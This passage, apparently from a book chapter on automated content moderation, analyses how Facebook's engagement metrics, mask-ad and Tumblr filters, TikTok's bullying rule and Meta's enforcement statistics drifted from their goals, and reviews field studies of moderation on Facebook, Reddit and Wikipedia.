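Mosseri (2018), as head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, such as a request for advice, and show them higher. He wrote that goading people into commenting did not count as meaningful interaction, and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that did it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. According to Hagey and Horwitz's (2021) Wall Street Journal report, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site because of the change.

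Facebook also had a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and its staff never really worked out why. A CNN report on the internal documents, carried by KEYT, dates the plan to December 2017, when the company settled on a metric it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

Facebook used a points system as a proxy for meaningful social interactions (MSI). A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a message was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

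Leaving out the multipliers and thousands of other signals, a post's score for one user is roughly

(chance of a like × 1) + (chance of a reaction × 5) + (chance of a comment × 30).

Suppose the software predicts a 30% chance that a woman will like a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance that she will comment on it. The photo scores (0.30 × 1) + (0.01 × 30) = 0.60. For a post that insults people from her town, it predicts a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 5% chance of a comment. That post scores (0.02 × 1) + (0.04 × 5) + (0.05 × 30) = 1.72, so she sees it first. A higher multiplier for comments between friends would narrow the gap, but the score does not depend on whether a comment is friendly.

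People at Facebook chose the weights for meaningful social interactions (MSI), and software scored and sorted the posts. MSI ranked posts instead of removing those above a threshold, which gave more people a reason to adapt. Under a removal rule, someone whose posts score far below the threshold gains nothing by changing them. In a ranked feed, every post competes with the others, so any publisher can benefit from a higher score.

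### How publishers and parties responded

The change did part of what Zuckerberg had promised. In August 2018 tests, time spent on the site fell, comments declined more slowly than before, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

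In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's great successes under the new ranking was a list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Posts about self-care and animals struggled.

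In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers collected similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India.

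This is Goodhart drift, mostly of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial. Comments may have been fair evidence of friendly contact until publishers began writing posts to collect them. The evidence for this is largely testimony, some of it from people with a motive to blame the algorithm. A political party could use it to excuse its own nastiness, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. But the testimony is more persuasive than any one complaint, because people in several countries described the same pressure and were admitting to something discreditable. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, in which insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%. That adds little, because the count started in autumn 2017, before the change and during the conflict over Catalan independence.

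There was also translation error, because the formula gave points to quarrels from the first day. Facebook's data scientists traced much of the damage to reshares, where they found misinformation and toxicity "inordinately prevalent". One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health posts after less false content spread in tests of the change.

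Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending the change. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to serve a goal, but two years later a correction to MSI could launch only if it did not materially reduce MSI. This seems a clear example of what Goodhart described, in which authorities come to protect the target for its own sake.

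Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, replied that people exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the abuse. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is fair, but the narrower internal complaint was that the ranking had made posts on Facebook angrier. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

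### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on the documents, describes several years of argument over how much weight to give the "angry" emoji. In 2017, the emoji counted as five likes. Facebook cut this to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September.

Facebook had reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like", so the post must have made a stronger impression. But people also use the angry face to object to a post, and Facebook counted those objections in the post's favor. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to object this way, even though it would make Facebook show similar posts more often.

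In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. According to a separate report from that year, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other source. Staff proposed giving different emotions different weights worldwide, but Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won.

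Reason (2021) objected that critics had left out the "love" reaction, which had the same weight as "angry" and was used about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, against 429 million). The totals are right, and they make it unlikely that the formula favoured anger across the site as a whole. But a feed ranks individual posts, and a post with 1,000 angry reactions got 5,000 points from them regardless of how many love reactions other posts received.

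When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Managers had put off the fix for years, partly because they feared losing engagement. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes made at about that time. For example, "love" and "sad" began to count as two likes, and one-character comments stopped counting. Until then, a comment with only a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

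The scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that some reached a billion. Facebook demoted posts it thought harmful by halving their scores, which worked on ordinary posts but not on the few that were spreading fastest, because half a billion is still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. No post is millions of times more meaningful than the average one, so a score of a billion is nearly all error, the kind of heavy-tailed error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang had modelled.

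### The ban on mask advertisements

On 6 March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements and Marketplace listings for medical face masks. Crutsinger (2020) reported in *Facebook bans ads for medical face masks amid coronavirus outbreak* that the aim was to stop people from exploiting public fear of the virus. Automated systems enforced much of this human-written rule.

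Within a month, those systems were threatening to penalise volunteers who sewed masks for hospitals. *Facebook hampers do-it-yourself mask efforts*, Isaac's New York Times report, describes groups in Pennsylvania, Illinois and California. The software flagged posts in a Philadelphia group with thousands of supporters for breaking the rules on regulated goods. It sent members warnings, then threatened to stop them from posting or commenting. Organisers said it also threatened to delete whole groups.

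Meanwhile, some of the advertisements that the ban was meant to stop kept running. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* treats them as a continuing problem at both Facebook and Google, and in May BuzzFeed reported that Facebook was still earning money from scammers' mask advertisements. The rule was therefore both too broad and too narrow. Facebook never explained which features its software looked for. A plausible guess is that the software flagged donation drives because, like shops, they show masks and tell people how to get them, while it missed experienced scammers who disguised their advertisements.

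Facebook apologised after the organisers went to the press. It said its systems for preventing sales of masks needed by health workers had "inadvertently blocked" some donations. Nicole Jochym, the medical student who had started the Philadelphia group, supported the ban and asked only for better procedures.

The goal was also changing during those weeks. American health officials at first told the public not to buy protective gear, but in early April they began advising people to wear masks. Facebook allowed promotion of non-medical masks from 10 June. A filter that worked perfectly in March would have been wrong by May, even if no one had gamed it.

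### Tumblr's adult-content filter

Tumblr, a blogging site then owned by Verizon, announced on 3 December 2018 that it would ban adult content. In the announcement, titled *A better, more positive Tumblr*, chief executive Jeff D'Onofrio wrote that without such content more people would feel comfortable expressing themselves. Tumblr defined "adult content" mainly as photographs and videos of real genitals or sex acts. Nude sculptures and drawings were still allowed (Fortune, 2018), as was written erotica. Automated tools would find the banned posts, and people would train the tools and handle appeals. D'Onofrio warned that there would be mistakes.

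Tumblr's adult-content filter flagged ballet dancers, superheroes and a picture of Jesus, according to The Irish Times' *Tumblr adult content ban*. It also flagged troll socks, a tyre, a boot scraper and an inflatable flamingo on a design-patent blog run by Sarah Burstein, a law professor. *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, adds that the filter flagged Tumblr's own examples of acceptable content. Nearly all of Burstein's pictures were line drawings, and the written policy allowed even nude ones, so the filter apparently did not apply the policy's exceptions.

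Users publicised these mistakes under the hashtag #TooSexyForTumblr, but the classifier's errors were only part of the objection. Queer and sex-positive communities had found Tumblr unusually welcoming, and the ban on nudity itself made the site less welcoming to them. A flawless filter would not have solved this problem, because it would have removed more of their posts.

Tumblr may also have had aims that its announcement did not mention. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from the App Store the month before, after finding child sexual abuse material on the site. Pilipets and Paasonen (2022), in *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure*, place the ban directly after that removal. EFF also points to a new American law that made sites liable for some posts connected with prostitution. If Tumblr's real goal was to return to the App Store and avoid legal action, a crude filter that removed too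 much served that goal fairly well.

Tumblr declined to comment further on its users' reaction. New York City's human rights commission then investigated whether the ban had affected LGBTQ users more than others. Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* describes the 2022 settlement, in which the company agreed to have an expert check its algorithms for bias and to re-examine about 3,000 successful appeals. By then, Automattic had bought Tumblr and replaced the classifier. The settlement did not establish that the algorithms were biased, and the review of successful appeals leaves out users who gave up. A similar problem arose in March 2026, when an automated system wrongly banned several accounts, including some belonging to trans users (The Verge, 2026). Automattic apologised, restored the accounts and switched the system off.

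### TikTok's protection from bullying

People did more of the judging at TikTok. Its moderation guidelines had a section on users "highly vulnerable to cyberbullying", which gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Köver and Reuter reported this policy in *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, published on the German site netzpolitik.org in December 2019, using leaked documents and a source inside the company.

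Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether the person in a video belonged to one of these groups, often from 15 seconds of film. If they marked the video "Risk 4", the software showed it only in the country where the user had uploaded it. In Germany, that cut the possible audience from a billion to 5.5 million. For users TikTok considered especially vulnerable, a tag called "Auto R" kept a video out of the main recommended feed once it passed a certain number of views.

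TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got this limit automatically. Some had written about autism or disability in their profiles, several displayed rainbow flags, and others were fat and cheerful about it. One was Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten worker who posted dance videos. Nobody had told her about the list. After two of her videos became popular, she had received months of abuse, including messages telling her to kill herself, so the danger TikTok had in mind was real. But she had also gained thousands of followers, some of whom saw her as a role model, and she said this had made her stronger.

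TikTok made its mistake at the first step, when it replaced "bullying", an act, with "vulnerability to bullying", a property of its targets. A better classifier would not have helped, because a moderator who recognised every disabled person correctly would have hidden all of them. The rule could also have looked successful, because people who are seen by fewer others will probably receive fewer insults. Constantin Grosch of the disability organisation AbilityWatch said that measures against bullying should restrict the acts and not the victims.

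According to the source, TikTok's moderators repeatedly objected to the policy, but managers in China dismissed their comments. A spokeswoman said the company had adopted the rules early on with good intentions, never meant them as a long-term solution, and had since replaced them. The Guardian's *TikTok owns up to censoring some users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) presented her statement as an admission. According to the documents, the rules were still in force in September 2019, three months before the story appeared.

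### Removals before anyone reports

Companies also set targets for enforcement, and these can also drift. One of Facebook's best-known figures is its *proactive rate*. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines it as the share of violating posts Facebook acted on that it found before any user reported them. The rate for hate speech was about 97% in 2021.

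That number excludes posts that Facebook never found, which makes it easy to misread. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%*, for example, said that AI removed more than 97% of hateful or dangerous content. According to ProPakistani's summary of a Wall Street Journal report on the internal documents, employees estimated that automated systems removed only 3 to 5% of hate speech and less than 1% of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

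An invented example with 100,000 hateful posts shows that both figures can be correct. In the second column, the company has cut the number of people who review users' complaints.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes before any report | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Staff remove after a report | 1,000 | 200 |
| Proactive rate | 80% | 95% |
| Share of hateful posts removed | 5% | 4.2% |

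In this example, the proactive rate rises by 15 points even though the software is no better and more hate speech stays up. Something similar may have happened at Facebook. According to ProPakistani, the employees said that Facebook had reduced human review of hate-speech complaints about two years earlier, which helped make its AI look more effective than it was. A manager who wants the rate to rise can cause this kind of drift even if no users try to exploit the rules.

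Facebook (2021) answered that critics were using leaked data to create a false picture. It said people should judge it by *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to violating posts. For hate speech this was 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, after falling by almost half over three quarters. Prevalence is the better measure of what users experience, because it takes account of posts that the software demotes without removing and gives more weight to posts that more people see. But it can be low while most hateful posts remain on the site, if few people see them. Because it is an average, it also doesn't show who sees them. At 0.05%, an average user who views 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once in ten days, but a member of a group under attack might see it every day.

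### Meta's narrower use of automation

In January 2025 Meta announced that its systems were removing too much content. It had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its campaigns against large-scale spam. In a post quoted in eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, blamed the use of automated systems "to scan for all policy violations". Meta would now use the software to search for illegal content and very serious violations, and rely more on user reports for milder ones.

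According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), staff switched off software systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had halved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the later reduction at more than 75%.

A company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrong removals even if its judgment stays the same. Removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and those for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative than the number of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for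 Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. That is about one mistake in ten removals, which matches the lower end of the estimated error rate for December 2024. By mid-2026 precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures differ in coverage, but they suggest that the error rate per removal has fallen much less than the number of errors.

Meta prefers to say that fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were removed by mistake. That rate amounted to at least 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Across the two platforms, that is more than half a million a day.

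It is harder to say whether users saw more harmful content as a result. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose much more over the following year and a half.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
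| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The reported prevalence roughly tripled. Each explanation is believable, but together they make it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the narrower use of automation. If reviewers label more strictly, prevalence rises even though nothing on the site has changed. SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights organisation, similarly objects that Meta changed its hate speech rules in the same month, so posts it now permits no longer count as violations.

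Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count that found a sharper deterioration in comments aimed at American politicians. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. Politics may have become more heated over the same period, so these counts alone can't establish the cause. They are compatible with Meta's averages because comments to lawmakers are a tiny share of what people view on Facebook.

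Meta has begun to automate more of its work with language models, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits them with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in half a year. Overall precision did not suffer, which is a good sign for newer systems. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, said that AI tools would also help to measure prevalence from the next report onwards. If similar models both remove posts and count what is left, any type of post that they all overlook will be missing from the statistics.

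Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers measure precision by checking a sample of removed posts against the company's policies. This tests whether the rule matches the policy, but not whether the policy matches the goal. By that test, TikTok's limits on disabled users would have scored well whenever a moderator had identified the disability correctly.

### Choosing which errors to make

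*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), a law review article, opens with the mask ban and argues from it that any rule on a site with billions of posts will wrongly block some posts and miss others it should block. Demanding that platforms get every decision right is therefore pointless. Platforms should instead decide what error rate is reasonable and which kind of error they prefer, and be candid about both.

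Suppose a strict version of the mask filter blocks 450 of 500 scam advertisements and 300 innocent posts, while a lenient version blocks 300 scams and 50 innocent posts. The strict version stops 150 more scams but also blocks 250 more innocent posts. Which is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. In March 2020, when hospitals were short of masks, blocking a volunteer sewing group might have done more harm than letting a scammer cheat a shopper, or less if the scammer was selling useless masks to nurses. The harm also depends on what the platform does with flagged content, since holding a volunteer's post for an hour of review is far less harmful than removing the whole group.

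Douek thinks platforms were right to accept more mistakes during the pandemic if the alternative was hardly moderating at all. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, she gives another example: Facebook adopts emergency measures before tense elections, slowing the spread of inflammatory posts and accepting more false alarms while the risk of violence is high. By contrast, Meta chose in 2025 to accept fewer false alarms for milder violations.

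The argument fits some of these cases better than others. It assumes that a platform must give up some of one good to get more of another, but when Facebook removed the points for anger, harmful content fell and activity did not. TikTok also wasn't choosing between two kinds of error when it hid the people it meant to protect. A company can too easily describe a bad design as a painful trade-off. Douek's own conditions give some protection against this, because a platform that had to publish and justify its error rates would have to show that the trade-off existed. She told Hendrix that independent people should verify such data. Nearly all the figures now come from the companies.

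### Rules that work unnoticed

In her interview with Hendrix, Douek also cautions that individual mistakes don't prove a system is inadequate, though they may be a sign that something larger has gone wrong. Complaints are a skewed sample. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, once received 20 times as many appeals from people who had lost their own posts as from people who wanted someone else's removed, but that doesn't mean Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

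Leaks are skewed in a different way. The memos about MSI came largely from employees whose job was to look for harm, and a journalist with thousands of documents will choose the alarming ones. Leaks are still very good evidence of what a company knew, when it knew it and which fixes it refused. They can also include favourable findings, such as users' greater trust in posts from close friends. But they rarely include the totals needed to calculate how common a problem was. Burstein's flamingo proves that Tumblr's filter could make an absurd mistake, but not whether the filter was wrong about one harmless image in ten or one in 100,000.

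People rarely notice when moderation works. A shopper who never saw a fraudulent mask advertisement doesn't know that it was removed, and users don't create hashtags to collect pictures that a filter judged correctly. Meta says that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Even if many of those removals were wrong, the rest must have protected a very large number of people without their knowledge. The figure doesn't include the scams that got through. To estimate how many did, someone outside the company would have to check a random sample of all advertisements by hand, including those that nobody flagged.

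## Field experiments and natural experiments

Researchers can't use Meta's own figures to separate the effect of its narrower use of automation from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. An experiment avoids this problem by comparing similar people, some under the rule and some not. Platforms seldom let outsiders run experiments on their systems, so researchers have altered what volunteers see in their browsers. They have also looked for *natural experiments*, in which something arbitrary, such as a cutoff, already divides people into comparable groups.

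Field experiments and natural experiments can both show that a rule caused a change. Whether they also show that the platform got the change it wanted depends on which outcome the researchers measured.

### Deleted comments on Facebook

Facebook uses a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement. The software hides comments that score above one threshold, and readers see them only if they choose to show all comments. It deletes comments that score above a second, higher threshold and warns the writer. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng (who worked at Meta) and West measured what happened after each action, using 412 million comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022.

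Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing comments that scored just above a deletion threshold with comments that scored just below it. Comparing writers of deleted comments with everyone else would not have isolated the effect of deletion, since people who post threats differ from people who don't. But if the threshold were 0.90, a comment at 0.901 and one at 0.899 would be about equally violent, and neither writer could have aimed for one side of the threshold. A sudden jump in the writers' later behaviour exactly at the threshold is therefore very likely an effect of the deletion.

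The threshold doesn't settle every case, because a user's report can bring down a comment that scored below it and other systems can spare one that scored above it. The researchers corrected for this with a division:

effect of a deletion = (jump in the outcome) / (jump in the chance of deletion)

Suppose the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, while the average number of rule-breaking comments a writer posts in the next week falls from 0.23 to 0.17. Only half of the writers lose a comment because of the threshold, so they must account for the whole fall of 0.06. Each of these deletions therefore prevents about 0.12 rule-breaking comments.

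In the week after a deletion, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer comments per first-time offender, compared with an average of 0.23 for writers just below the deletion threshold. First-time offenders also wrote 4.6 fewer comments each, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, the fall in rule-breaking remained (0.19 fewer hidden or deleted comments), but the fall in commenting had shrunk to about two comments and was no longer statistically significant. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, showed a similar fall in rule-breaking.

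It matters that the drop in rule-breaking lasted, because people who say less will also break fewer rules. In the large experiment behind *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts, and to a lesser extent because they became less likely to share toxic ones. On Facebook, the commenters seem to have resumed commenting without breaking the rules as often as before.

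Deletion also affected the rest of the thread if the thread was short. When 20 or fewer comments preceded the deletion, Facebook hid or deleted about 0.95 fewer later comments, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. In longer threads the researchers found no clear effect, perhaps because fewer people see any one comment. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on writers or threads. The difference between deletion and hiding may come from the warning, which would fit what moderators said in interviews, or from the lower threshold for hiding. Comments just under the deletion threshold were mostly hidden already, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing.

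The outcome is the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so Facebook's enforcement is both the treatment and the measure of its effect. Writers who responded to a warning by making threats in words that the classifier misses would appear to have reformed. But Facebook also hid or deleted 0.88 fewer comments by other people in the thread. Evasion explains that drop less well, because these people received no warning and no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so they had no reason to disguise what they wrote. This is some of the best evidence that an automated rule can do what its makers intended.

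The stated goal of Facebook's policy is to prevent offline violence, which the study did not measure. Nobody read the threads to see whether the discussions had improved, either. After a deletion, short threads had about 13 fewer later comments, compared with an average of 28 in similar threads. Losing those comments was a gain if they would have been part of a fight, but some might have been sensible discussion of the post.

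### Hiding toxic posts from readers

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) changed what readers saw without restricting what writers posted. In the summer of 2022, they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded their activity for two weeks. Then, for six weeks, it hid from a randomly chosen half of them every post and comment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier. The posts below moved up to fill the gap, usually before anyone could notice.

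The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms would have shown, which cut the average toxicity on participants' screens by 73%.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 1.3 minutes a day less (9%) |
| Time on YouTube | 0.6 minutes a day less (7%) |
| Time on Twitter | No clear change |
| Posts and comments loaded on Facebook | 23% fewer, counting the hidden ones |
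| Advertisements loaded on Facebook | 27% fewer |
| Time on 38 similar sites without the filter | 1.8 minutes a day more (22%) |
| Toxicity of participants' own posts | 30% lower on Facebook, 25% lower on Twitter |

Overall engagement fell slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations on the index the researchers had specified in advance. A broader index fell by 0.05, but that result is only borderline statistically significant under a more cautious calculation of the margin of error. The results for Facebook are firmer.

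These results fit poorly with Jigsaw's idea, which Detoxify inherited, that toxic comments make people leave. If that were true of readers in general, hiding such comments should have made them stay longer. Instead, people using an extension that hid toxic comments left Facebook sooner, opened 13% fewer comment sections on Twitter, and posted less from their phones, where the extension didn't work.

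One possible reason is that the labellers were predicting their own behaviour, and people may expect to walk away from a quarrel that they would stay to watch. Another is that most toxic comments a person reads are about somebody else. The experiment averaged results over hundreds of readers, few of whom were under attack at any moment, so it can't show whether toxicity drives away the people it targets.

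Less time on a site also doesn't mean that the conversation has got worse. A newcomer to the computer-help forum who gets the right answer in the second reply may leave after three minutes, while a thirty-reply argument about whether he should have read the manual could keep him there all evening. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the same idea in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that they would want more money to read hateful posts again, which suggests that they disliked the posts that had drawn them in. Posts that were only profane had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than cleaner versions.

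Participants' own posts scored as less toxic, which seems to favour the rule, although the scores came from the same kind of classifier as the filter. Participants didn't know that a filter was running, and it never touched their own posts, so they had no reason to write around it. This makes the lower score better evidence than it would be after a warning. The most likely explanation is that people who see less abuse reply with less of it, though the classifier is so sensitive to swearing that it may also have picked up a change in vocabulary.

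### A filter that made its users lonelier

The 2022 experiment also measured participants' well-being and found no effect, but only about half of them answered the questions. In a follow-up, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) made mental health the main outcome and tracked 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For some users, an extension hid posts and comments that scored above 0.33 on Perspective. For others, it hid a similar share of posts at random, to check whether people simply dislike having their feeds disturbed. For the rest, it hid nothing.

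Filtering toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, which came to 0.7 points on a common anxiety questionnaire scored out of 21. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding posts at random had no such effect on mental health, so the harm seems to have come from losing toxic posts in particular.

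Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the filter cut people off from social contact. Much of what it hid came from ordinary people in their feeds, and most of the toxic political posts with a clear allegiance came from the user's own side. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends. This explanation is less certain than the main result because it relies on comparing groups that the researchers did not assign at random. But it fits a known fault of Perspective, which scored friendly insults as toxic, so some of the hidden posts may have been banter.

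The questionnaires didn't depend on the classifier, so this outcome could contradict the score, and it did. The study measured readers' state of mind, which is only part of what a platform means by healthy conversation, and left out the people whom toxic posts attack. The researchers, whose funders included Jigsaw, propose labelling toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to look, or treating posts from peers more leniently than posts from influencers. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating.

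### Advice before posting

With its Post Guidance feature, Reddit has tried applying rules to a draft while the author is still writing it. Moderators write the rules, which are much like AutoModerator's. On the computer-help forum, someone who forgot to name her operating system could learn this before posting instead of from a removal notice an hour later.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in 33 volunteer subreddits. People started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer, yet the number of "successful contributions" rose because a smaller share of posts was removed afterwards. For example, a subreddit that went from removing 300 of 1,000 posts to removing 130 of 870 would keep 740 posts instead of 700. Newcomers and veterans benefited about equally, and the gains were largest in subreddits that had relied heavily on AutoModerator or wrote many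 guidance rules.

The number of posts removed by human moderators did not change significantly, so the improvement must have come largely from posts that automated rules would have removed. This is useful because authors can fix a missing detail and get an answer, whereas they may not try again if their post is removed. But success here is measured largely by compliance with the rules, since posts did better by meeting them before submission instead of after. If a rule was badly chosen, like the r/technology bot's list of banned words, Post Guidance would still help people follow it more efficiently. The 13% fall in submissions is also hard to judge, because some of the missing posts were presumably spam or duplicates, and others may have been good questions from people who lost patience.

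### Wikipedia's newcomers

Wikipedia has the longest record of automated quality control, and its goal of a good encyclopedia that volunteers maintain is more definite than most. In 2006, vandals began inserting the name of Squidward, a cartoon character, into articles across the site. An administrator called Tawker built a bot that recognised such edits by simple text patterns and undid them. By 2012 its successor ClueBot NG, which used machine learning, was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. Other tools, such as Huggle, queued suspicious edits so that a person could reject each one with a click.

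Vandalism stayed visible for less and less time, but the number of active editors began to fall after reaching 56,400 in March 2007. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) argue that the tools were part of the reason. They studied "desirable newcomers", whose first edits showed that they were trying to help, and counted them as surviving if they edited again between two and six months later. The share of newcomers who were desirable had held steady, so the site was not simply attracting worse people. Yet experienced editors were rejecting more of the desirable newcomers' work, and fewer of these newcomers survived.

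Good newcomers were more likely to leave Wikipedia when their edits were rejected, and significantly more likely still when the reviewer used an algorithmic tool. Halfaker and colleagues blame the tools' impersonal manner and the aggressive style of editing they encouraged. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message, often a warning, from such a tool. Reviewers who used these tools were also less likely to follow Wikipedia's custom of discussing disputed edits.

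The study was observational. It didn't randomly assign newcomers to a tool or a human, and reviewers may have used the tools on the clumsiest edits, made by people who would have given up anyway. Comparing only desirable newcomers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The tools also can't explain the whole decline, because Wikipedia was tightening its standards in the same years and had fewer easy articles left to write. The study does measure whether newcomers stayed, which a vandalism dashboard would leave out. A bot could score well by undoing a beginner's honest mistake in five seconds, even if Wikipedia lost an editor as a result.

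### Flags for human reviewers

Wikipedia later tried a gentler form of automation, in which software flags edits and a person decides whether to undo them. The ORES system scores each edit by how likely it is to be damaging, and a page of recent changes marks edits above certain thresholds with coloured flags for "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) used these thresholds as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Facebook's. It compared edits that scored within 0.03 of a cutoff on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Halfaker had helped to build ORES.

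The researchers wanted to know whether flags make reviewers fairer. Reviewers with little time look for signs of trouble in the editor instead of the edit, such as having no account or no user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile). The philosopher Paul de Laat, borrowing from Schauer, calls this profiling. It catches vandals, but it also puts honest editors without accounts under suspicion, while registered editors get away with the same behaviour.

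| Editor | Flag | Edits undone, just below the threshold | Edits undone, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | Maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Unregistered | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, no user page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

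At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap between unregistered and registered editors shrank from 18 points to about 6 because reviewers became much stricter with registered editors, not more lenient with unregistered ones. In the last two rows, by contrast, a flag widened the gap between editors with and without user pages from under 2 points to nearly 11. At the highest threshold, flags also affected unregistered editors more than registered ones, though TeBlunthuis and colleagues trust that result less because bots on some editions undid such edits automatically.

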